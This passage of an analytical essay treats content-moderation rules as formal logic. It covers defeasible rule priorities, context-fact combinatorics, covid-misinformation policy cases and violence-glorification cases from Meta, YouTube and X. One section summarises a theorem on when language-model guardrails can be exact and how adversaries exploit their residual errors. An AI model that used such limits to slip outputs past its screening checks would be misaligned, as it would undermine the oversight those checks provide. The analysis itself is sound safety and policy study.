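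Criticism of the guidance is about the agency and can be compatible with all of its advice. Someone who writes "The CDC took too long to recommend masks" agrees with the CDC about masks. Someone who writes "The CDC is wrong about covid" rejects the guidance without saying which part, so there is no particular $p$ to check. Officials criticize guidance too. When the mask advice changed, the surgeon general acknowledged that it had been "confusing to the American people", the Los Angeles Times reported.

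If a platform counts criticism of guidance as contradiction, people can't use the platform to argue for changing that guidance. In March 2020, such a rule would have covered a post asking the CDC to recommend masks in shops, nineteen days before the CDC did so.

### The violence rule and the exemption

The request about violence has a similar form:

$$\text{Remove}(x)\ \text{ if }\ \exists e\,\big[\text{Violent}(e)\ \wedge\ \text{Glorifies}(s,x,e)\big],$$

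where $e$ is an event and $s$ is the person whose attitude counts. The author has to say whether $e$ must have really happened, whether anyone must have been hurt and whether a lawful act of war qualifies. If a user quotes a general, $s$ could be the user or the general. The author also has to decide whether praising a person counts as praising what the person did. "He was a wonderful father", written about a murderer, may be a relative's honest memory or a way of honoring the murder.

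The rule needs an outside authority again if the policy treats lawful force differently, even though this formula seems to have none. Suppose a shopkeeper shoots an intruder and a neighbor posts "Well done." Whether the neighbor has praised a crime or a legitimate act of self-defense may depend on a trial two years later, and then on an appeal, so the rule now needs a court for $a$ and a date for $t$.

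The third request, to exempt political and historical figures, becomes

$$\text{Keep}(x)\ \text{ if }\ \exists h\,\big[\text{Figure}(h,t)\ \wedge\ \text{Role}(h,x)=r\big].$$

Here $h$ is a person and $r$ is the person's role in the post, such as its author, the person in the picture or the source of a quotation. The formula omits the scope of the exemption. In June 2020 someone might have posted archive film of a mayor mocking masks during the 1918 influenza pandemic. The mayor is a historical figure, but the request doesn't specify whether the exemption applies to the health rule or only to the rule about violence.

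### Rules that give way to other rules

The formulas can contradict each other. If a head of government posts something that contradicts the health guidance, the first formula gives "remove" and the third gives "keep". This makes the formulas unusable in classical logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. The rule writer could add each exemption to the removal rule as a further condition ("and the poster is not an official, and the picture is not historical, and ..."), but would have to rewrite the rule for every new exemption.

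The usual alternative is to use *defeasible* rules, which hold unless a stronger rule applies. A small set might look like this:

- $r_0$: keep any post.
- $r_1$: remove a post that contradicts the health guidance.
- $r_2$: remove a post that glorifies violence.
- $r_3$: keep a post by a serving official.
- $r_4$: keep archive material that shows a historical figure.
- $r_5$: remove a post by a member of a group on the platform's list of violent organizations.

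The author must also state which rules are stronger than which. Suppose $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_5$ each override $r_0$, $r_3$ overrides $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $r_4$ overrides only $r_2$. The system finds every rule that applies to the post and discards any that conflicts with a stronger one among them. If the remaining rules agree, they give the verdict. For the film of the mayor, $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_4$ apply. The health rule $r_1$ overrides the default $r_0$, but the author has not ranked $r_1$ against $r_4$, so the system is left with one rule for removing the film and one for keeping it. The author can resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other.

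Two exceptions can also conflict. Suppose a member of parliament belongs to a militia on the platform's list and posts about road repairs. The exception for officials, $r_3$, keeps the post because voters should be able to see what their representatives say. The exception for violent groups, $r_5$, removes it because the platform doesn't want to help the militia recruit. The order above doesn't rank these two exceptions against each other.

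Lawyers have two old maxims for conflicts like this. Under the first, the more specific rule applies, but neither rule is more specific here, since most members of parliament belong to no militia and most militia members hold no office. Under the second, the later rule applies, which would make the verdict depend on the order in which the platform's staff happened to write the two exceptions. So someone has to decide whether a violent group should lose its place on the platform even after people have voted for it. A formal system without a ranking can at least report that it has no verdict and pass the post to a person.

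### An office that begins and ends

The exemption for officials also needs a date. The table shows two posts by a politician who takes office on 1 March and leaves on 30 September. Both posts would break a rule if an ordinary user had written them, and the three columns show three ways of reading "political figure".

| Post and review | In office when she posted | In office at the review | Has ever held office |
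|---|---|---|---|
| Posted 10 February, reviewed 1 April | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Posted 10 February, reviewed 1 November | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Posted 10 June, reviewed 1 November | Keep | Remove | Keep |

The first reading gives stable verdicts, but it leaves out candidates, whose statements voters arguably need to see most. Under the second reading, her posts from June lose their protection when she leaves office, and the platform would have to remove part of the public record of her term. The third reading permanently protects everything she has ever posted, including anything she wrote as a teenager.

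Officials have a first and a last day in office, but nobody becomes a historical figure on a particular date. The policy's author therefore has to invent a test, such as a number of years since death.

### Counting the combinations

The rules so far depend on facts about the context of a post. Suppose that the violence policy uses ten of them, each with a yes-or-no answer:

1. The violence really happened.
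2. Somebody died.
3. The law permitted it.
4. It happened in the past ten years.
5. The poster speaks in their own voice.
6. The poster is joking.
7. The poster holds office.
8. A historical figure appears.
9. The poster was a victim.
10. The post reports news.

Ten such facts have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and a complete policy gives a verdict for each combination. An eleventh fact doubles the number. If the system may also answer "unknown" for any fact, as it often should, ten facts have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations.

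Each of the 1,024 cells can hold either verdict, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible policies, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. If an author labels a thousand posts, each from a different cell, 24 cells are still open and nearly 17 million policies fit all the labels. A classifier trained on those labels fills in the remaining cells by generalizing, and the author may never find out which verdicts it chose.

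Written rules settle far more cells. A rule that mentions one fact, such as "keep news reports", settles 512 cells, and a rule that mentions two facts settles 256. Once the rules and their priorities cover every cell, a program can compute the right label for any post from its attributes, which is how some experiments produce test cases with known answers. But whoever writes "keep news reports" approves 512 situations and probably pictures only a few of them. One of those situations is a news report by an official who was joking about a recent killing.

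Posts are spread unevenly across the 1,024 cells, so the number of cells doesn't measure the work involved. Some cells are nearly empty, such as those for posts in which the poster was a victim of violence that never happened. Others may hold half of the platform's traffic. Only data about actual posts can show which cells deserve their own rule.

### What a theorem about guardrails takes for granted

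If an author has filled in every slot and ranked every exception, could a program then enforce the policy without mistakes? *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) answers this question for guardrails, which are programs that screen content against a policy before anyone sees it or acts on it.

A policy is a set $B$ of forbidden strings of text. A guard is a computable function that takes a prompt and a language model's output, and either blocks or passes the output. An *exact* guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The policy is *decidable* if some algorithm, given any string, finishes and correctly reports whether the string is in $B$. The theorem is that when the model can output any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

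An algorithm that decides $B$ can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to decide whether any string $w$ is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so we run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, one after another, until it produces $w$. The search must succeed because every string is a possible output. We then give the guard that prompt and $w$, and its answer is correct because the guard is exact.

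If no algorithm decides the policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct them, and the corrected guard would be an algorithm that decides the policy. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Some policies are undecidable. Amer and colleagues show this for a rule that forbids exactly the false sentences of arithmetic, and for rules that judge a program by what it does when it runs. A finite list of banned phrases, however, is decidable.

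Amer and colleagues are careful not to overstate the theorem, which concerns the number of strings and sets no minimum average error rate. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings covers all but a tiny share of what the model will produce. A guardrail that passes the permitted strings in that set and blocks everything else lets no violation through and almost never blocks a permitted output. The theorem is therefore compatible with a guardrail that makes one mistake in a billion ordinary posts.

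A low average error rate gives less assurance when an adversary is looking for the guard's mistakes. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of uses comes from an adversary, who gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability $\sigma$ and does harm of at least $\lambda$ each time. The expected loss per use is then at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary traffic. With one adversarial post in 10,000, a success rate of one half and harm of 1,000 units, this bound is 0.05 units per post. The bound holds for decidable policies too.

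If a platform caps the length of posts, only finitely many posts are possible. Any finite set is decidable, because a program could in principle look up each post in a table, so an exact guard exists for any fixed policy on that platform. But the proof doesn't show how to work out the correct entries in the table.

The three requests are hard because somebody has to translate the post and the guidance into logic, which involves deciding, for example, whether "not required" means "should not". Undecidability is probably not the difficulty. No algorithm can tell for every pair of statements in first-order logic whether they contradict each other, but advice about masks is much simpler. Once somebody has translated the post and the guidance into a few yes-or-no statements, a computer can check them for contradiction almost instantly.

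The theorem also takes the set $B$ as given, and Amer and colleagues treat how to specify it as a separate question. A category request is compatible with many sets, one for each way of filling the slots, and the post about masks belongs to only some of them. The supporter's post about the bombers is identical to the victim's, so no set of plain strings can separate them. The policy has to classify posts together with their context, and someone must first decide which facts about the context to include.

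Amer and colleagues warn that when policy writers are unsure which set to block, choosing the larger one isn't automatically safer, because the blocked material may contain a warning, a remedy or an argument that would expose a fault in the policy. They don't report an actual case, but the post of 15 March comes close to being one, since the loose test would have removed advice that the CDC adopted less than three weeks later.

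A policy writer can also get exact enforcement by choosing a cruder rule, such as a ban on every post that contains the words "masks don't work". This ban is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, since it covers a doctor who quotes the phrase to refute it and misses "masks do nothing".

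## Cases from platforms that tied covid rules to health agencies

Platforms adopted rules much like the covid request and spent three years revising them in public. Case reports about those rules can show that a failure happened and how it came about, but not how often such failures occurred, because reported decisions are a skewed sample, like the disputes that reach a court.

### Why covid looked easy in March 2020

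Before the pandemic, the large platforms generally refused to remove posts just for being false, even posts about medicine. Their executives said platforms shouldn't be "arbiters of truth". In *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation* (2025), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek describes how suddenly this changed.

Until January 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, removed misinformation only when local experts warned that a particular post could contribute to imminent physical harm. A new rule then let it remove "entire categories of false claims" worldwide, according to Clegg (2022), then the company's president of global affairs, in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*.

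Platforms gave two reasons for treating covid differently. False claims about the virus could lead directly to physical harm, and authorities, chiefly WHO and the CDC, could say which claims were false. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the time that such claims were "just in a different class" and that it was easier to write policies that were "a little more black and white". YouTube's then chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said in an interview quoted by Gigafact that anything that went against WHO's recommendations would violate YouTube's policy.

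Both reasons apply to a post that tells people to drink bleach, because anyone who follows the advice gets hurt and every health agency rejects it. But a post can be harmless even though it contradicts an agency, or dangerous even though no agency has commented yet. A rule that relies on both reasons is well justified only for posts to which both apply.

### Why the category did not hold

Douek gives four reasons why the category broke down. The virus was new, so official guidance kept changing and sometimes conflicted. Platforms that had promised black-and-white rules then had to reverse them, and they explained the reversals badly. Critics took each reversal as proof that removing false claims also removes true ones.

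Covid also became partisan. President Trump promoted useless or dangerous treatments and made mask-wearing a political issue, so agreeing with a medical claim became a way to support a candidate. Platforms drew criticism both for removing politicians' false claims and for leaving them up.

Her third reason is secrecy. Platforms exchanged information with the White House, the surgeon general and the CDC, but never made clear to the public when they were deferring to experts and when they were taking instructions from the government.

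Politicians kept asking platforms to remove more, and "medical misinformation" grew to include claims with little connection to anyone's health. Some platforms removed posts that blamed 5G phone networks for spreading the virus. People did burn cell towers because of that theory, but Douek points out that an arsonist knows he is destroying property, while someone who swallows a fake cure doesn't know it will hurt him.

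This is one scholar's reading of press reports and company statements, and it can't establish how much each reason mattered. The last reason probably mattered less than the essay suggests. Mask advice was strictly about physical health and still became political, so a platform that moderated only for physical harm would still have faced political disputes. Douek concedes that there may have been no good answer at the time.

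### Masks, the origin of the virus and mislabelled facts

Early in the pandemic, several platforms banned advertisements for masks. Facebook announced on 10 June 2020 that it would allow ads for non-medical masks. By then the CDC had been recommending cloth face coverings for 68 days, and WHO had been telling governments for five days to encourage masks. Facebook's rule lagged behind the guidance, but the case is weaker evidence of censorship than critics suggest, because the ban applied to sellers and a platform might have wanted it for other reasons, such as protecting hospitals' supplies. The company later reversed its position on masks and began removing false claims that discouraged people from wearing them.

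The claim that the virus was man-made is a more troubling case. In February 2021 Facebook lengthened its list of banned claims on the advice of WHO and others, as Fortune (2021) reported. The list included this claim until late May, and users who repeated it risked losing their accounts. Twitter and YouTube allowed the claim throughout, though all three companies said they were following authoritative sources.

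Neither of the original reasons for removal applied well here. Believing that a laboratory made the virus doesn't make a reader more likely to catch it, and the CDC had not called the claim false. *Inside the CDC's Campaign To Police COVID Speech* (Brown, 2023), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that when Facebook asked, the CDC answered that a man-made origin was "technically possible" but "extremely unlikely". The wording of the ban also caused trouble, because a virus that came out of a laboratory isn't necessarily man-made. The laboratory could have built it, or could have lost one that its staff collected from bats. A moderator who read "it came out of a lab" had to guess which the user meant.

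Lifting the ban didn't show that the claim was true, only that Facebook had been treating an open question as closed.

Twitter, by contrast, misapplied its own rule. Its policy was aimed at misleading posts, but Douek cites a Washington Post report from August 2022 that Twitter had labelled factual information about covid as misinformation. Platforms had warned that they would make more mistakes during the pandemic because they were relying more on automated systems and had fewer people checking them. A label also leaves the post up. Critics still saw such mistakes as evidence of intent, and it is hard to prove them wrong from outside.

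### Asking the CDC about one claim at a time

The internal emails that Reason obtained show how Facebook deferred to the CDC day to day. Facebook staff sent the agency lists of claims found on the platform and asked whether each one was false and whether it could "contribute to vaccine refusals" if people believed it. CDC officials also warned Facebook about topics they saw spreading.

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation, read a sample of similar correspondence and described what it found in *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023). In the sample, Meta identified the claims and the health authority assessed them. One claim was that covid vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority replied that there was "no evidence" for this and that unfounded fear of heart problems could lead people to refuse vaccination.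 It also mentioned reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in teenage boys and young men.

That answer was careful, but it is hard to turn into a decision about a post. "No evidence" is weaker than "false", and many people who write that the vaccine "gave my son heart trouble" won't know the difference between a heart attack and myocarditis. To apply the answer correctly, a moderator would have to distinguish the two conditions even in posts that don't.

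The emails are also relevant to who made the moderation decisions. Brown and her colleagues at Reason argue that the companies may not have freely chosen to consult the CDC, because they were under so much political pressure. In July 2021, for instance, President Biden accused platforms of "killing people". The Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over this pressure in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they hadn't shown an injury that entitled them to sue. The Court observed that platforms "had independent incentives to moderate content and often exercised their own judgment". That leaves open the possibility that officials influenced some decisions, and the emails alone don't show which ones.

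### Turning the category into 80 claims

Meta's policy had three conditions for removing a post. There had to be a public health emergency, the claim had to be false, and it had to be "likely to directly contribute to the risk of imminent physical harm". Public health authorities judged falsity and harm. A moderator can't phone WHO about every post, so Meta published a list of specific claims that it said met the conditions. By 2022 there were about 80, in five groups:

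- the existence or severity of covid, such as the claim that nobody has died of it;
- how it spreads and who is immune, such as the claim that 5G transmits it;
- guaranteed cures and preventives, such as a cream that stops infection;
- discouragement of good health practices, such as the claim that vaccines make people magnetic;
- access to health services, such as the claim that hospitals kill patients to sell their organs.

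Meta also wrote exceptions for several of the cases that are hard to express in logic. It allowed political statements such as "COVID mandates don't work", obvious jokes, and questions such as "Do vaccines cause autism?" A personal story could stay up if it identified the person it was about, made no categorical claim, and didn't urge anyone to act. That test allows "My aunt Rosa was ill for a week after her shot" but not "My aunt Rosa was ill for a week, so don't get it".

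The list made the rule much easier to apply, because matching a post to a stated claim is simpler than working out whether it contradicts an agency. Meta trained classifiers in 19 languages to do the matching. But some entries were far broader than others. The Oversight Board contrasts the claim that distancing orders were a cover for installing 5G equipment with the claim that distancing "does not help prevent the spread". The second is itself a category, because a user might mean that distancing never works, or that it doesn't work in a crowded apartment where eight people share a kitchen.

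Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million posts and other items under the policy and restored 1.3 million of them, just under 5 percent, after appeals. The number of wrong removals could be much higher, because many users never appeal and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had capacity.

Meta told the board that it couldn't say how common covid misinformation was on its platforms, partly because the definition kept changing. It did have figures for three weeks in March 2022, when covid content made up 1 to 2 percent of views of Facebook posts in the United States. About 0.1 percent of those covid views were of content that broke the rules, or 10 to 20 of every million post views. The figures don't show how much of this content people would have seen without the removals.

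### A review that never took place

In July 2022 Meta asked the Oversight Board whether to keep its policy of removing 80 claims about covid. In April 2023 the board said Meta should keep removing them for as long as WHO declared a global emergency, but should start reviewing each one. It suggested doing this every three or six months, with input from virologists, free-speech experts and scientists who disagreed with the consensus. It also recommended that Meta publish its reasons, any role that governments had played, and a log of changes to the list.

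The board had good grounds for asking. Meta had already changed its position on at least two claims, one about the virus's origin and one about its death rate. It told the board that it had no information suggesting the other claims were no longer false, but this was a poor answer because it had not gone back to the health authorities to ask.

The board also recommended that Meta explain that by "false" it meant false on the best evidence available when it last re-evaluated the policy. Meta agreed. This explanation is honest, but it also ties the rule to the evidence from the last review until Meta reviews the policy again.

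Two weeks after the opinion came out, WHO ended the emergency. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* that the condition for removing covid claims globally no longer held, so it would not review the individual claims. From June 2023 it enforced the rules only in countries that still had an emergency, and only when someone brought a post to its attention. WHO's announcement therefore ended the worldwide rule for claims about magnetism and disputed claims alike, and nobody published a judgment on which of the 80 claims had deserved removal.

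Twitter also dropped its covid policy, in November 2022. YouTube ended several of its covid rules in 2023 and has since retired the rest. In September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told the House Judiciary Committee that creators would get a chance to return if YouTube had terminated their channels for repeatedly breaking covid rules that were no longer in effect. Repealing a rule doesn't ordinarily cancel the penalties for breaking it. Alphabet's offer makes sense if the old rules were a mistake, or if a permanent ban was too harsh for breaking a temporary rule, so the offer doesn't establish that the videos were accurate.

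### Was deference reasonable?

Defenders of the policies can point to the conditions of 2020. The Oversight Board found Meta's measures proportionate because nobody could consult widely on each claim at the height of an emergency, and many of the people it heard from argued that Meta should err on the side of saving lives. The milder alternatives also looked weak. Fact-checkers never got to the vast majority of posts in their queue. When Meta tested neutral labels that linked to official information, covid misinformation was about as common among users who saw none of the labels as among those who saw all of them.

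Most of the listed claims were also plainly false, such as the theory that masks contain tiny worms, and only two or so of the 80 are known to have needed correction. That doesn't mean most removals were right, because no published figures show how the 27 million removals were divided among the claims, and a few broad or disputed entries could account for a large share. Experts told the board that misinformation on the platform fell substantially after the removals began, but they lacked the internal data to demonstrate it. Some feared that it would return. Kekatos (2023), in *Health experts worry as Meta rolls back some COVID misinformation policies*, reports such worries after Meta's change in June.

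Critics object that the policies suppressed claims that were true or unsettled, and Meta has partly conceded the point. Zuckerberg wrote to Congress in 2024 that the company had "made some choices" it wouldn't make again. Douek's test comes from American free-speech law, which lets the government punish a lie for causing a specific harm but not merely for being false. She doesn't think platforms must follow the law's standard, but she thinks they still need to show harm when they label a subject "medical".

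Her example from Florida shows how a health agency can misuse such deference. In 2024 the state's health department told television stations to stop running ads for an amendment to protect abortion access. It called the ads a "sanitary nuisance" that would endanger pregnant women. A federal court found that the department had violated the free-speech rights of the group behind the ads. A platform that automatically deferred to the local health authority might have taken them down.

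On this evidence, platforms could easily justify deferring to health agencies in the spring of 2020, but it became much harder later. By 2022, Meta had had two years to recheck its list, and the emergency no longer explained why it hadn't.

### A health agency in dispute with itself

The early covid rules depended on each country having a health authority with one position. This has not been true in the United States since 2025.

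In May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the CDC to stop recommending covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He also replaced the members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who advise the CDC on vaccines. In November the CDC rewrote its web page on autism to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause it. In December WHO announced that its experts had reviewed the research again and found no causal link.

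On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating all children against from 17 to 11. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups were already suing over earlier changes and challenged this one too. On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended the new schedule, the appointments of new members to the CDC's vaccine advisory committee (ACIP) and all their votes (Georgetown CCF, *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*, 2026). The ruling was preliminary, but it effectively restored the earlier schedule, according to History of Vaccines. The government appealed, and its lawyers complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, 2026).

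On 29 May, President Trump then ordered the CDC to align with an assessment that called for fewer childhood vaccines (CBS News, *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*). A second order, on 10 August, restated the 11-disease schedule that the court had suspended and gave the health department 90 days to plan for it (AJMC, *Trump Childhood Vaccine Order*, 2026). A White House official described the second order as a way to give Americans information that the court had blocked (Mitchell, *Trump Adds Flexibility to Childhood Vaccine Schedule in Attempt to Combat Autism*, 2026). A standard clause in that order requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" (Trump, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans*, 2026), and it was unclear whether the order had any legal force.

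A moderator looking for "the guidance" on childhood vaccines in August 2026 would have found four candidates.

| Schedule | Diseases covered for all children | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, before January 2026 | 17 | Effectively restored by the court in March |
| CDC, 5 January 2026 | 11 | Suspended, with an appeal under way |
| President's order, 10 August 2026 | 11 | Signed, but of unclear legal force |
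| AAP, 2026 | 18 | In use, but not a government schedule |

Reports of the August order give different starting totals. *Executive Order Calls For Fewer Routine Childhood Vaccines, Doctors Push Back* (Vohnoutka, 2026) describes a cut from 17 diseases to 11, while *Trump signs executive order overhauling childhood vaccine recommendations* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) describes a cut from 18. The AAP's figure comes from YubaNet. *Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026) reports that some pediatricians had begun steering patients from the CDC's website to other sources, including their own.

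### What YouTube and Meta tell a moderator to do

Neither company's published policy specifies which authority prevails when authorities disagree. The campaign group C-Fam pointed out this gap when YouTube's rule named both local health authorities and WHO without explaining what would happen if they disagreed (C-Fam's *YouTube to Silence Abortion Dissent in New Misinformation Policy*). YouTube has since dropped WHO from the rule, which settles conflicts between WHO and a national agency but not conflicts within a country. "Local health authority" could mean the CDC or a state health department, and in 2026 the CDC's own schedule depended on a court case.

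YouTube lists "The MMR vaccine causes autism", about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, as an example of a banned claim. But its general rule bans content that contradicts the local health authority's guidance, and in November 2025 the CDC wrote on its website that a link had not been ruled out. A post saying that the vaccine causes autism goes further than the CDC did, but whether it contradicts the CDC depends on how strictly one defines contradiction, as with the post about masks in shops. "Vaccines do not cause autism" fits worse with the CDC's page, but YouTube would have no reason to remove it, because the policy also requires a serious risk of egregious harm.

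A moderator would presumably follow the list of examples. Besides its warning about delays, YouTube notes that its policies may not cover all of the authorities' guidance, which lets the company keep an example that the local authority no longer supports. Most doctors would welcome that result, but it means that YouTube, not the health authority, decides what counts as misinformation about autism.

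Meta's current rule has the same structure. As of August 2026, Meta's *Misinformation* calls for removing false claims about vaccines when "public health authorities" conclude that they are false and likely to lead people to refuse vaccination. It doesn't name the authorities or specify whether they must agree. The listed claims include "Vaccines cause autism" and the claim that getting several vaccines in a short time is dangerous, "even if that timing is medically recommended". The president's August order told federal officials to recommend spacing vaccinations over separate visits. A supporter who defended the order by saying that giving several shots at once is dangerous would break Meta's rule.

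A list can also leave up posts that an open-ended rule might remove. Suppose a user writes, "Healthy babies don't need the rotavirus vaccine." The restored CDC schedule and the AAP recommend that vaccine for all babies, while the August order does not. YouTube's decision could depend on which of them counts as the guidance. Meta's list doesn't include the claim that a vaccine is unnecessary, so the post stays up whichever authority is right. Meta would probably reject the same sentence in an ad, because its *Vaccine Discouragement* policy bars ads that advise people not to get vaccinated.

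Meta says in its misinformation policy that it cannot comprehensively list what is prohibited, because "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute". It contrasts this with graphic violence and hateful conduct, where it can specify what it prohibits and people can follow the rule even if they disagree with it.

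## Cases from rules against glorifying and inciting violence

Applying rules about violence often requires facts that aren't in the post, and some of the best-documented mistakes happened because a moderator followed a clear rule. Meta's contrast between misinformation and graphic violence suggests that rules about violence should still be easier to write than rules about misinformation. They don't change whenever a health agency changes its advice, and Meta, YouTube and X have all written theirs in some detail.

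### The rules, clause by clause

Meta has no general ban on glorifying violence. Its *Violence and incitement* policy mainly covers threats, which Meta defines to include calls for violence and expressions of hope that violence will happen. The only violence the policy forbids glorifying is gender-based violence committed by a partner or in the name of honor.

Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* bans glorification more widely, but only of the groups, people, ideologies and events that Meta has designated. Glorifying them means justifying their violence, celebrating it as an achievement or wishing to join in. Meta allows news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation, but users must make their intent clear. If it is ambiguous, "we default to removing content". One ground for designating an attack is multiple-victim violence, which requires that at least three people die or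 suffer serious injuries. Praise for a gunman who shot one person therefore breaks this rule only if Meta has designated him or the attack on another ground, such as terrorism.

Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* policy mostly covers pictures. Meta removes videos of dismemberment or visible innards outside medical contexts, and puts a warning screen over most other violent deaths. It also removes "sadistic remarks", which are captions or comments that express pleasure at someone's suffering. A remark counts only if it accompanies a picture that would get a warning screen and doesn't show self-defense. "Good riddance" would probably count under a photograph of a body, but wouldn't in a post without a picture. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* summarizes the policy as removing content that "glorifies violence", a phrase the policy doesn't contain.

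YouTube's *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy* bans praising or memorializing prominent terrorists "in order to encourage others to carry out acts of violence", so this rule depends on the user's purpose. But the policy's list of examples bans songs that celebrate terrorist leaders, whatever the singer's purpose. The list also includes "Glorifying violence against civilians", without defining either term.

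YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* ban footage of torture, street fights or corpses posted "with the intent to shock or disgust viewers". They make exceptions for educational and documentary videos, but the context must appear in the images or audio, and a title or description "is insufficient". A later passage on footage of war zones accepts context in the title or description. A video of a bombing without narration, with the place and date given only in the title, therefore fails the general requirement for context but may be allowed under the war-zone passage.

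X's glorification clause applies only where "harm occurred", so it doesn't seem to cover praise for a bomb that failed to go off. X also bans wishing for someone's death, but if a post expresses outrage at the perpetrators of major harm, X may only reduce its reach. Meta usually doesn't treat "I hope they kill the terrorists" as a threat.

X's wording has also changed. Twitter's *Glorification of violence policy* (2019), written before the company became X, was aimed partly at posts that might inspire others to copy an attack. The current clause doesn't mention imitation, so moderators don't have to predict whether a post will lead to it, but the clause also covers praise that would inspire nobody to copy an attack. Twitter's *Violent Speech Policy* banned coded incitement outright, whereas X now lists it as content whose reach it may restrict.

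### The facts a verdict needs

| Fact | A rule that depends on it | Where a moderator could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the violence was real | X's condition that "harm occurred" | Sometimes in the picture, otherwise in news reports |
| Whether the force was lawful | X's lighter treatment of self-defense | Outside the post, perhaps in a later court ruling |
| The speaker's attitude | Meta's ban on sadistic remarks | Partly in the caption, partly in the user's other posts |
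| Who did it and to whom | Meta's ban on glorifying designated groups | In the platform's lists, some of them confidential |
| The audience | YouTube's ban on staged violence that viewers could take for real | In data on followers and shares |
| The likelihood of imitation | Twitter's rule of 2019 | Nowhere, because someone has to predict it |

Only the speaker's attitude is regularly visible in the post, often in a single word. Platforms sometimes replace a missing fact with one that is easier to check. For instance, Meta removes admissions of serious violence but exempts violence by soldiers and police. Moderators therefore don't have to decide whether the force was lawful, but the exemption as worded would also cover a soldier who boasts of shooting a prisoner.

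### "Death to Khamenei"

In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, with his beard forming a fist around a blindfolded woman. The caption directed the Farsi phrase "marg bar" at the government and Khamenei. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters commonly use it to mean "down with". A moderator removed the post as a threat. Facebook barred the user from posting anything for seven days and from posting in groups for thirty. Its software closed the user's appeal before anyone read it.

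The moderator had followed Meta's guidance. The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) explains that Meta generally allowed "death to X" because it reasoned that death "is not itself a method of violence". Meta's internal guidance made an exception for people at high risk, and the confidential list of these people included heads of state. Moderators therefore had to remove any post that used the phrase against a head of state, whatever else the post showed. A language model with perfect Farsi would also have removed the cartoon if it had followed that guidance.

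After the board took the case, Meta restored the post as newsworthy but maintained that it broke the rules. By then more than a month had passed, and the official hijab day that the user was protesting against was over. The board found that the post had never broken the rules, because the slogan was political rhetoric and not a credible threat. It also thought a universal rule on "death to" was impossible. "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" is different because of the religious edict against the novelist and the attempts on his life. Similar shouts during the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, were also different, because politicians were clearly in danger and the crowd was speaking English, in which the phrase isn't a stock political slogan.

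Meta's decision on the slogan had already changed several times. It allowed the phrase during fuel protests in 2019 and twice more in 2021, for an election and for protests about water shortages, but not during the hijab protests of 2022. In January 2023 it accepted the board's advice and allowed the phrase again, "in the context of the ongoing protests in Iran". Meta says in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader* that it has "limited ability to know someone's intent". That is a fair point, but the new wording is also unclear about when protests stop being ongoing. Iranians held nationwide protests again in December 2025, and it is unclear whether the 2023 wording covers them.

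### A poem about killing fascists

In April 2022 a user in Latvia posted a photograph of a body lying in a street in Bucha, a Ukrainian town where Russian troops had killed civilians. The text argued that the Russian army "became fascist" and that Ukrainians would want revenge, as Soviet soldiers had in Germany. It ended with lines from "Kill him!", a wartime poem by the Soviet writer Konstantin Simonov, including the words "kill the fascist". Another user reported the post as graphic violence. A moderator removed it as hate speech, and a second moderator agreed.

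Meta restored the post when the Oversight Board selected the case, and three weeks later put a warning screen over the photograph. The Oversight Board's *Russian poem* (2022) overturned both the removal and the screen. The board read the quoted lines as describing a state of mind, in a post that warned about cycles of violence. Meta had also argued that Simonov's fascists were Nazis, and that its rules permit calls for violence against Nazis. The board called this unrealistic, because the user was plainly comparing Russian soldiers to Nazis. It conceded that some readers might take the poem as a call to kill Russians now, but based its decision on the post's "primary meaning". That seems the better reading, but a moderator could reasonably have given more weight to those other readers.

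Meta applied the warning screen even though its internal guidelines required a visible sign of violence, such as blood or a wound, and the photograph showed none. It did so because it had confirmed from other information that someone had shot the person. Most of the board thought Meta should have followed its guidelines, while a minority thought the debris and the war were enough to justify the screen. Knowing more about a picture can therefore lead a platform to depart from its own rule.

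The board also pointed out that the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants but not prisoners, so "kill the soldiers" may urge a lawful act or a war crime. But lawfulness isn't the only consideration. The board had earlier upheld the removal of a post in which a regional ministry in Tigray, Ethiopia, called for killing soldiers who did not surrender. Ethiopia was at war, and the ministry's page had about 260,000 followers.

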